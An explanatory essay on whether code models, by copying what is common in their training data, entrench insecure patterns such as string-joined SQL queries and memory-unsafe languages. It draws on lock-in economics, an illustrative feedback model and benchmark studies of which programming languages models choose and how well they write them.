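# Whether training-data prevalence locks in insecure programming languages and practices

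## What code models learn from, and what makes code insecure

A code model is a large language model that writes software. It learns from existing programs, most of them public, many old and some insecure. One worry is that code models repeat whatever was most common in the code they learned from, that people publish the results, and that later models learn from those results. Old programming languages, outdated functions and well-known security mistakes would then become harder to replace, even where better options exist.

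Suppose a programmer asks a model for a Python function that finds a customer in a database by name. One possible answer builds the database command by joining pieces of text:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

Another answer keeps the command and the name apart, which programmers call a parameterised query:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
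```

Both versions work for a customer called Maria. But if someone types `' OR '1'='1` into the name box, the joined version becomes a command to return every row where the name is empty or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the visitor receives the whole customer list. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database commands. In the parameterised version, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds nobody. The safe version takes no more typing than the unsafe one. But the programmer's request didn't mention security, so the outcome depends on the model's default, which is what it writes when the prompt leaves the choice open.

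### From public code to a working model

The leading commercial developers do not publish their training corpora, the text and code on which they train models. Most of the detailed knowledge therefore comes from open corpora, above all The Stack, a series of collections of public source code. The original version held 3.1 terabytes in 358 programming languages after duplicates were removed, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes the latest version, which captures the code-hosting site GitHub as it stood in August 2025. Its training subset contains about 4.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from 173 million repositories (project folders) in 713 languages. Companies including Nvidia and JetBrains trained models on earlier versions, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

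The corpus share of a language or coding pattern is the fraction of relevant examples that use it. This share depends partly on what programmers wrote and partly on the choices of whoever assembled the corpus. Curators often filter by popularity. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) kept only repositories from its own GitHub crawl with at least ten stars, the site's equivalent of a "like". *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) recounts that the developers of StarCoder, an earlier open model, picked 86 languages that either had more than 500 megabytes of code or were in the top 50 of a popularity ranking. Curators can also adjust shares directly. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) starts from the natural shares of 14 languages, then raises the weight of Python and lowers those of Dart, Scala and Lua.

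Developers also deliberately add model-written code to the training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists synthetic material that models derived from real repositories, including rewritten programs and translations between programming languages. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar additions to a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens. Developers can use such additions to shift the shares in either direction.

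Collections on this scale also include old mistakes. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, traced the files of The Stack's 2024 version through the histories of nearly all public repositories. They counted a version of a file as buggy if some project had later changed it and its programmers had described the change as a fix. About 17% of the files had a newer version somewhere, and 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes, so roughly 3% of the corpus had a known repair. Even the cleaned and deduplicated edition contained files vulnerable to 6,947 publicly catalogued flaws. One reason is that programmers copy files into other projects, where the copies can stay unrepaired after the original's maintainers fix the flaw. The method relies on key words in programmers' notes and misses flaws that nobody found or labelled, so 3% is better read as a rough indication than as a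 measured rate of insecurity.

Pretraining is the first pass over the corpus. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Formally, training minimises the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding text). It follows that common patterns become likely outputs. Treat the database lookup as a single choice, let *q* be the fraction of similar places in the corpus where programmers joined strings, and let *p* be the model's probability of doing the same. The average loss is

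−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

and it is smallest at *p* = *q*. If 70% of the examples join strings, an ideally trained model gives that option a probability of 70%.

The model's output can favour the common option more than its probabilities do. Many applications sharpen the probabilities before sampling by raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling, where *T* is a setting called temperature. At *T* = 0.5, the 70% becomes about 84%. An application that always takes the most likely option would join strings every time. Amplification means that a model chooses the most common option more often than that option's share of the corpus. The relevant share, however, is the one among similar contexts. A file that already uses parameterised queries, or a prompt that asks for secure code, resembles a different part of the corpus, with a different *q*.

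Post-training can change the odds again. After pretraining, developers train the model further with worked examples, human preferences between answers, or automatic rewards, such as rewards for code that passes its tests. One common method rewards good answers and penalises drift away from the pretrained model. At the optimum of that method, the odds of one answer against another are the pretrained odds multiplied by *e*^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In the 70–30 case, if the parameterised query's reward is higher by 2β, its odds rise from 3 to 7 to about 3 to 1, and the model writes the safe version roughly three times out of four. But if the reward depends only on whether the function finds Maria, both answers receive the same reward, Δ is zero, and the model still writes the unsafe version 70% of the time. Real training doesn't follow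 this formula exactly, but post-training can still override frequency when its examples or rewards favour the safe option over the unsafe one.

Code models often work as agents. The model writes code, compiles it (translates it into a form a machine can execute, which exposes some errors), runs tests, and revises the code until they pass. This tends to remove mistakes that the compiler or tests detect. SQL injection vulnerabilities can remain because an ordinary test looks up an ordinary name, not one written to attack the database. Adding a security scanner would give the agent a better chance of catching them.

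### Patterns, interfaces and memory

Security specialists call a flaw in a particular product a vulnerability, and the type of mistake behind it a weakness. The standard catalogue of weaknesses is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the American non-profit MITRE. SQL injection is CWE-89, one of 956 entries in MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*. Below, "weakness class" means a category of this kind. The worry about prevalence concerns three kinds of insecurity, each needing a different remedy.

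The joined database command above is a vulnerable pattern, meaning an unsafe way to write something that the same language and library also let programmers write safely. The example is in Python, but switching languages would not fix the problem, because the same mistake is possible in Java or Rust.

A deprecated interface is a function or library feature that its maintainers advise against using and may remove. The C function `gets` reads a line of input with no limit on its length, and the C committee dropped it from the 2011 standard because nobody could use it safely. But deprecation often has nothing to do with security, so counts of deprecated calls are a poor measure of insecurity. The maintainers of pandas, a Python library for data tables, removed its `append` method in 2023. A model that still writes it produces a program that stops with an error but does not help an attacker.

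Then there is the language itself. C and C++ let a program read and write memory that it should not touch. Take two lines of C:

```c
char name[8];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The program reserves eight bytes and copies the user's input into them without checking that it fits. A 20-character input takes 21 bytes, counting the end marker, so 13 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This is a buffer overflow. The overwritten memory may include the address the program will jump to when the function finishes, and an attacker who chooses those bytes well can take over the program. A related error, use after free, occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may now hold an attacker's data. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go, Java and Python prevent both errors by default. They check each memory access and stop the program if it is out of bounds. To prevent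 use after free, Go, Java and Python manage the release of memory automatically, and Rust's compiler rejects code that might use memory after its release.

The guarantee has limits because Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in blocks marked `unsafe`, and its standard library relies on such blocks. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI scanning system to find several memory errors in the library, some of which a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger.

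The usual estimate is that memory errors account for about 70% of vulnerabilities in large C and C++ products. The best evidence that changing language lowers this figure comes from Android. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell from over 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the falling share was not just the result of growth in other flaws. Google achieved this by focusing on new code rather than rewriting old code. Between 2020 and 2022, its programmers added far more C++ than Rust to Android, but in the first three quarters of 2025 they added slightly more Rust.

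Vander Stoep also compared vulnerability densities. Android's C and C++ code has historically had around 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. In about 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one potential vulnerability, a buffer overflow that it fixed before release, which gives 0.2 per million. The comparison is uncontrolled, since the Rust code is younger and people have had less time to find its flaws, and the Rust estimate is rough because it rests on a single bug. These doubts matter little given the size of the gap, because ten more such bugs would raise the Rust density to only about two per million lines.

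An operating system is not typical of all software, and the wider rankings look different. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) orders weaknesses by how often they occur and how severe they are. The list draws on 39,080 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page that others open, comes first and SQL injection second. MITRE also ranks the weaknesses behind flaws that attackers are known to have used, and there memory errors matter more:

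| Weakness | Rank among all reported flaws | Rank among exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 2 | outside the top 10 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 3 |
| Use after free | 7 | 2 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 1 |

The ranking of exploited flaws is based on only 182 cases, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* cautions that some kinds of attack are harder to detect than others. Neither ranking measures what share of serious vulnerabilities across all software comes from memory errors, but both show that a complete move to memory-safe languages would leave injection flaws in place.

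### The claim in four links

The worry about prevalence is really a chain of separate claims:

1. An option's corpus share shapes the model's default.
2. The default shapes what people adopt.
3. What people adopt shapes the next corpus.
4. The option that gains from this is less secure than an available alternative.

If all four hold strongly enough, the result could be lock-in, where an inferior option persists because leaving it takes more effort than it is worth to any one user. Persistence alone does not prove that models are responsible. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes a study by the US cybersecurity agency of flaws that attackers have exploited. Of those flaws, 41.5% belonged to weakness types that have appeared in MITRE's annual list nearly every year since 2019. These types were already recurring before code models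 were widely used, so people can repeat these mistakes without them.

Any one of these links can fail while the others hold. Corpus share may not determine a model's default, since developers can reweight languages before training and reward safer answers afterward. Programmers may not adopt the default, because they may name another language in the prompt, an existing project may require a particular one, or a reviewer may reject the unsafe query. Adopted code may also never enter a later corpus. Companies keep much of their code private, and filters such as the ten-star rule exclude most small projects. Jahanshahi and Mockus assert that flawed model output is used to train other models, but they measured the flaws already in one corpus, not whether model-written flaws enter later ones.

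Favoring what is common in training data can make a model's code more secure or less secure. Python is among the most common languages in public code, and some model developers give it extra weight in training. It is also memory-safe, so a model that prefers Python to C because Python is more common is less likely to produce buffer overflows. But if the same model builds database commands by joining strings, because that is also common, it spreads SQL injection vulnerabilities, which memory safety does not prevent.

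## How a technology gets locked in

The theory of lock-in comes from economics, and its standard example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David asked why people still typed on a layout from the 1870s when, he believed, a faster one had existed since 1932. He explained it by path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options.

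Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, filed for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, struck the paper from underneath, out of the typist's sight, and jammed when they rose in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. By David's estimate, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, so another layout could still have won. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam and came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row, DHIATENSOR, can spell over 70% of English words. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY as well, even though the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

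David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. Typewriters and typists became technically interrelated, because a machine was worth more to an office if typists already knew its keys. There were also economies of scale, since each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new machine made the layout more worth learning. Finally, the investment in skill was hard to reverse. Rearranging a machine's keys was cheaper than retraining a typist, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

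Programming languages fit this account well. A company with a large C program needs C libraries, C compilers and people who can read C, all of which are plentiful because other companies use C too. It cannot move to Rust without rewriting code or making the two languages work together. Deprecated interfaces fit less closely, though replacing one can mean changing every call to it in an old program. Building database commands by joining strings hardly fits at all, since a programmer can learn to write parameterised queries in minutes. If new code still joins strings, the cause must be habit, ignorance or, since code models arrived, feedback through the corpus.

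### How small events pick the winner

David compared the contest between keyboards to a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The simplest version starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two in three, and if that one is red too, the chance rises to three in four. Early draws matter far more than late ones, since the thousandth changes the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share of red eventually settles, and from this starting point every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

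The simple urn produces path dependence without a monopoly, because both colours keep a share. A monopoly needs stronger feedback. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback*, studies urns where the chance of adding a colour is proportional to *m*^α, with *m* the number of balls of that colour. Setting α = 1 gives the Pólya urn, where 60 red balls and 40 black give a 60% chance of adding red. At α = 2 the chance is 69%, which is more than red's share of the balls. If α is above 1 and balls arrive one at a time, one colour eventually takes every new ball. If α is below 1, the colours even out, according to *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018).

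Luck matters much less once an urn holds many balls. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, shows that when α exceeds 1 and a colour already holds more than half of a large number of balls, its share almost certainly never falls much below that level. Public code is like a very large urn, so if its most common patterns became common by chance, that happened long before anyone trained a code model.

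The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can get locked in even when every user chooses sensibly. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) is the best-known version, and the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out the mechanics. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, a property called increasing returns.

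Suppose that users choose between technologies A and B one at a time, and that each is equally likely to prefer either. Each user values the preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. While the two are close, people follow their own preferences, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random with each arrival. But once A is 21 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, because 8 + 2.1 is more than 10, and A's lead can only grow. The same applies to B. One of the two eventually reaches a lead of 21, after 441 arrivals on average. An early lead of ten, which might come only from the order in which people arrived, raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 74%.

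Arthur concluded from this that once a technology has locked in, a subsidy to its rival achieves nothing unless it is large enough to move the whole market to the rival. Increasing returns don't always end in monopoly, because both technologies may survive if the benefits of adoption level off. Arthur's examples of lock-in include FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s that people adopted for good engineering reasons and later found hard to leave.

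The same forces can favour a safer technology. Sun Microsystems set out to exploit increasing returns with Java, and so spread a memory-safe language. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then Sun's chief technology officer: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

### When persistence is a mistake

The claim that QWERTY is the worse keyboard is disputed. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Earle Strong ran a controlled test for the US government's General Services Administration in which QWERTY typists took 100 hours of retraining on Dvorak to regain their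 old speed. He then gave them further practice alongside equally able typists who practised on QWERTY, and Dvorak showed no advantage. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) supports David on path dependence, but also concludes that the layout was close to the best available solution to the jamming problem in 1873. Although QWERTY is good evidence that early choices last, it therefore does little to show that they do harm. Cowan (1990) describes a different case, the light-water nuclear reactor. It came to dominate civilian nuclear power largely because the US Navy had already developed it for submarines, although many considered other designs better.

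In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis generalize their criticism. They argue that some early choices last without doing harm, and others look wrong only in hindsight because nobody knew of a better option at the time. They count lock-in as a real failure only if a better alternative was known and feasible, and the gain from choosing it exceeded the cost, including the cost of coordination. They think such cases are rare because anyone who spots one can profit from fixing it.

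Liebowitz and Margolis responded to one of Arthur's numerical examples. In it, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and ends up better if enough people adopt it. Arthur's adopters all pick A. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that if each person's payoff depends on the final number of users, and everyone knows the figures and expects a large market, all of them can do best by choosing B from the start. Even if users are badly informed, an owner of B could pay the first ones to join and recover the money later. Their historical example is home video. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975, two years before RCA brought the rival VHS format to the US market. But RCA's machine recorded for four hours and Betamax for two, and by the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

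Applied to insecure code, the objection becomes a set of tests, the first of which is whether a better option was known. For database queries, it plainly was. For memory safety, the answer depends on the date. Someone who chose C for an operating system in 1985 had few practical memory-safe alternatives, so that decision may be regrettable now without having been a mistake, whereas a team that chooses C++ for a new system component today has Rust available.

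The gain must also exceed the cost of switching, which is much higher for old code than for new code. Using a parameterised query in a new program takes no extra work. Replacing millions of lines of working C is expensive, although code models are making it cheaper, and leaving some of that code alone may be the right decision. Google's focus on new code in Android is consistent with this reasoning. So the survival of old C code doesn't by itself show harmful lock-in. Better evidence would be new code that repeats the weakness when a safer version would have taken about the same effort.

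Liebowitz and Margolis object that if a locked-in technology is worse than an alternative, someone should be able to profit from moving people to the better one. This objection seems weaker for code than for video recorders. Sony and its rivals owned their formats and could expect to earn back what they spent promoting them, but nobody owns the parameterised query, the safer way to pass user input to a database. The programmer who accepts a model's suggestion to join that input into the query text is also usually not the customer whose records leak. The objection fits Google better, since it controls Android and bears much of the cost of Android's security flaws, and it did switch to memory-safe languages for much of its new code.

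The claim about training data is true only if the outcome depends on the corpus, which the lock-in argument doesn't test. If models would build database queries by joining strings just as often after training on a corpus full of parameterised queries, the problem is real, but the prevalence of insecure code in the training data didn't cause it.

### Why programmers choose the languages they do

Programmers tended to choose languages that were already popular well before code models could influence them. Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, combined records of more than 200,000 open-source projects with several surveys. In one survey, 1,679 people rated 14 possible influences on the language of their latest project. Open-source libraries ranked first, and over 60% of respondents gave them medium or strong importance. The next four were existing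 code, the group's prior use of the language, and personal and team familiarity with it, while safety and correctness ranked tenth.

The project records support the same conclusion. The six most popular languages accounted for 75% of projects on SourceForge, then a leading site for open-source code. When Meyerovich and Rabkin gave each starting language equal weight, developers kept the same language for their next project 18% of the time and moved to one of the top six 52% of the time. A simple model based on a language's popularity and the developer's previous language predicted over 75% of choices.

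Learning new skills was less of a barrier for programmers than for typists. About one respondent in five learned the main language of their latest project while working on it. Code models should lower this barrier further, since a programmer can ask for Rust code without having mastered the language, but programmers will still need libraries and compatibility with existing code.

These figures are limited because the respondents volunteered, mostly after following links from technology sites, and the SourceForge records end in 2010, before Rust was a practical choice. The surveys also show only which factors accompanied a choice, not which caused it. Still, the low rank of safety is plausible. In *Socio-PLT*, Meyerovich and Rabkin observe that many language features have benefits that programmers cannot see directly or immediately. Preventing a buffer overflow is one such benefit, so it may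 influence programmers less than a missing library, which stops work the same day.

### An illustrative model of the corpus loop

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It reduces the feedback loop to a single choice between an insecure and a secure option, such as joining strings or using a parameterised query. It has four quantities:

- *s* is the insecure option's corpus share.
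- *g* is the amplification exponent, which sets how strongly the code model favours the more common option.
- *n* is the fraction of the next corpus that is new code.
- *r* is the share of new code that people or tools make secure whatever the corpus contains, for example through a scanner that blocks joined strings.

The code model picks the insecure option with probability

*f*(*s*) = *s*^*g* / (*s*^*g* + (1 − *s*)^*g*),

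and after one round of writing code and retraining, the insecure share becomes

(1 − *n*)*s* + *n*(1 − *r*)*f*(*s*).

The formula for *f* is the same feedback rule as in the urns above, with *g* in place of α. An ideally trained model at temperature *T* follows it exactly with *g* = 1/*T*, so a temperature of 0.5 means *g* = 2.

If *s* = 0.8, *g* = 2, *n* = 0.2 and *r* = 0, the insecure option starts with 80% of the corpus, and the model picks it with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Its share then rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.94, or about 0.83. With no outside push, the share keeps rising towards 1.

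Now let tools and reviewers secure 10% of new code, so that *r* = 0.1. To find where the share stops moving, set the next share equal to the present one. The *n* cancels, so the rate of new code affects the speed of change but not the resting points. Apart from *s* = 0, these are the solutions of

2*s*² − (3 − *r*)*s* + 1 = 0.

At *r* = 0.1 the solutions are about 0.885 and 0.565. Any share that starts above 0.565 ends up at 0.885, which is stable. The lower solution is a tipping point, below which the insecure option dies out. This is a simple case of lock-in, because the same tools and the same 10% push lead to opposite results depending on the starting share.

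The equation has real solutions only while (3 − *r*)² is at least 8. Once *r* exceeds 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, the stable insecure share disappears and the insecure option dies out from any starting point. The required push depends on the strength of amplification:

| Amplification exponent *g* | Chance of the insecure option at *s* = 0.8 | Push *r* needed to end lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no amplification) | 0.80 | any constant push above 0 |
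| 1.5 | 0.89 | above 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.94 | above 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.98 | above 0.25 |
| model always picks the majority option | 1.00 | above 0.50 |

In the first row (*g* = 1), the model copies the corpus in proportion, so without a push an insecure option with an 80% share stays at 80%. With a push, each round multiplies that share by 1 − *nr*. At *n* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, the option loses 2% of its share per round and halves in about 34 rounds. Lock-in in this model therefore requires amplification as well as prevalence, and even then a large enough push ends it.

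A push just above the threshold works slowly. At *g* = 2 and *r* = 0.2, an insecure share of 0.8 takes 41 rounds to fall below one half, while at *r* = 0.5 it takes six. The push could then stop, because amplification would favour the secure option. Curators could get the same result faster by cutting the insecure share of the training corpus below the tipping point, as long as the removed material didn't return in the next collection. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.1 leaves the insecure option dominant, but raising it to 0.2 eventually eliminates that option, which closely parallels Arthur's point about subsidies.

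Research on repeated training uses similar equations. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) models a training set that combines old data, fresh human data and the latest model's output. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that a relatively small amount of high-quality real data can stabilise training even when synthetic data is abundant. But this stability is useful for security only if the human code is secure. Suppose *g* = 2 and half of all new code comes from people who still join strings 80% of the time, while models write the other half. The human code then keeps the insecure share at about 0.89 instead of letting it climb to 1, but it also keeps adding insecure examples to the training data.

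Whether *g* exceeds 1 in practice has to be measured, and the answer may differ between programming languages and query patterns. Two papers give reasons to expect some amplification. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) reviews evidence that rare expressions disappear first when models train repeatedly on model output, and suggests that post-training may strengthen the effect. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found drops in the diversity of concepts in real chatbot conversations that coincided with new model versions, and treats this as partial support for a feedback loop between people and models. Both papers concern natural language and ideas, so neither gives a value of *g* for code.

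The model also assumes that people keep whatever the code model writes and choose freely among the options for each new piece of code. In practice, additions to a C program are usually written in C, and the difficulty of switching can preserve a language even at *g* = 1. The model leaves out differences in quality, too. Programmers abandon options that work badly for them, which helps the secure option if its advantages are visible and hurts it if it is slower or harder to use.

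Finally, it omits training signals that don't come from the corpus, such as rewards for secure code. Suppose post-training gives the secure option the 2β reward advantage from the earlier example, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. At *s* = 0.8 and *g* = 2, the chance of the insecure option falls from 0.94 to 0.68. That is below its corpus share, so the share starts to fall even with *r* = 0. If the insecure option had started with more than about 88% of the corpus, its share would still have grown despite the same reward.

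## Which languages models choose and how well they write them

The first step in the lock-in argument is that models default to what is common in their training data. Programming languages are a convenient way to test this, because anyone can see which language a program is in. The test covers both choice (which language a model uses when the prompt doesn't name one) and competence (how often its code works in a language the prompt does name). A model may write good Rust on request and still never use it otherwise.

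### What models choose when the prompt leaves the language open

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took programming tasks from six existing collections, dropped any that mentioned a language, and asked each model for three solutions to each remaining task. Python appeared in the solutions to 90% to 97% of the tasks, depending on the model, and no other language reached 11%.

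One collection, AixBench, gave a different result. Its reference solutions are in Java, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 53.5% of the tasks and Python for 38.8%, although the prompts never mentioned Java. Presumably the tasks were worded like the descriptions that accompany Java code, so Java was common in the training text that most resembled them.

Twist and colleagues also asked eight models for the initial code of five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, mostly because it is slow. The projects were a web server that handles many requests at once, a graphical interface for several operating systems, a fast trading platform, a library for running tasks in parallel, and a "system-level application". Each model received each request 100 times. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 model-project pairings (58%), and JavaScript was in eight. Rust did not appear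 in any of the 4,000 responses.

The models' advice often differed from their code. When the researchers asked them to rank the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the most used language in only 7 of the 40 pairings. Some models left Python off the list and then wrote the project in it. This may be because the two requests resemble different parts of the training data. Articles that compare languages often recommend C++ or Rust for fast software, whereas short pieces of code that follow a plain-English description are often in Python. In a follow-up experiment, the models listed suitable languages before writing any code. Their recommendation then matched their code in 23 of 30 cases, and some of the programs were in Rust. The default language is therefore only weakly locked in, at least for programmers who ask for recommendations first.

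The same models also favoured older libraries. Across 525 Python tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. When asked for a new web server, the models used Flask, which dates from 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, a fast-growing alternative from 2018, in 9%. Models may be similarly slow to use Rust, since much of the public Rust code is recent.

All eight of these models date from early 2025 or before. The most useful evidence on newer models comes from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each task, the model got a compiled program and its user documentation, but no source code or internet access. It could use any language to write a program that behaved the same way. The 200 original programs ranged from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the FFmpeg video software,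 and nearly all were written in Rust, Go, C or C++.

Python was the most common choice, at 36% of the 1,800 runs, followed by Rust at 25%, Go at 20%, C and C++ together at 13%, and shell scripts at 6%. Models differed widely in their choices. GPT 5.4 wrote 79% of its programs in Python, Gemini 3.1 Pro 56%, Claude Opus 4.6 20%, and Claude Opus 4.7 14%. The two Opus models mostly used Rust and Go.

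The tasks were too different for the results to show that Rust's share rose from zero to a quarter within a year or so. The models used the original program's language in exactly half of the runs, although the prompt didn't state it. A well-known name such as SQLite, or the style of a program's help messages, could reveal it. Models used the original language for 70% of the Go programs, 46% of those in C or C++ and 44% of those in Rust. No model fully reproduced any of the 200 programs, so these figures describe attempts rather than finished software.

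Yang and colleagues then repeated the test, requiring the new program to be in a different language from the original. Python's share rose to 51%. The scores of both Opus models fell, but those of all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. So a model does not always pick the language in which it does best.

### How well models write each language

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), named after sociologists' term for "the rich get richer", tested how well five models write code in nine languages. Each model attempted 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, in every language, and LeetCode's automatic judge checked all 135,495 programs. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt in six of the languages. Every model's scores for C++, Java and JavaScript were within seven percentage points of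 its score for Python.

| Model | Python | C | Go | Rust | Erlang | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 71.2 | 24.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 1.3 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9 | 47.1 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.0 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 24.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Turbo | 37.0 | 21.7 | 33.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

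The models performed much worse in Erlang, a language from the telephone industry, and Racket, which is used mainly in teaching and research. Most of the failed programs in these languages did not compile. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 3,011 Erlang programs, of which 2,918 failed to compile and none passed.

Gu and colleagues also compare five popular languages with four they class as less popular (Go, Rust, Erlang and Racket). They report gaps of 29 to 45 percentage points between the groups. Simple averages of the pass rates in their results give smaller gaps, of 22 to 36 points. Most of that difference comes from Erlang and Racket, which trail the popular group by 30 to 56 points, depending on the model, while Go and Rust trail it by only 2 to 15.

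C is the relevant baseline for memory safety. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in Rust than in C, while the other three models did worse. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in Go than in C. These results are hard to explain mainly by popularity, because C ranked third in the popularity index that Gu and colleagues used, Go seventh and Rust thirteenth.

Qwen3-Turbo's 2.2% in Rust also looks suspicious. The same model solved a third of the problems in Go, yet 2,915 of its 3,011 Rust programs failed to compile. The cause could be answers that didn't follow LeetCode's template for Rust, or the model could simply be bad at the language. More generally, each program was a single attempt, written without compiler feedback. Agents get that feedback, and Rust's compiler is known for its detailed error messages.

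Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, avoided the template problem. They gave 24 models the same competition problems in 12 languages, and had every program read its input and print its answer as plain text, so that one set of tests could serve all the languages. On problems from February to May 2025, three of the strongest models scored as follows:

| Model | Python | C++ | Go | Rust |
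|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 74.0 | 75.8 | 56.7 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 63.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote Rust almost as well as Python, while the Qwen model scored more than a third lower in Rust than in Python. Both models presumably learned from much the same public code, which contains far less Rust than Python. The shortage of Rust in public code therefore doesn't necessarily make a model write it badly.

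Competition problems are short and self-contained, whereas *LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 agents on long changes to large existing programs, always in the program's own language. Each task came with tests that fail before the change and should pass after it. On average, the agents passed 48.5% of these tests in C and C++ projects, 46.3% in Rust, 31.7% in Python, 21.7% in TypeScript, 13.5% in Go and 6.0% in Java. This order has little to do with popularity, but each language came with different projects, some of which may have been harder, so the results don't isolate the effect of the language. The order also changes when only fully completed tasks count. The best agent completed 32% of the Python tasks, while the best results for C and C++, Rust, Go and Java were all between 11% and 14%.

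Working programs can also cost more to generate in rare languages. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, compared how many tokens agents use to write solutions in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. When working in an unfamiliar language, agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile, and sometimes wrote a prototype in Python before switching to the required language. Users pay for the tokens used in these attempts, so a language can be at a disadvantage even when the agent eventually succeeds.

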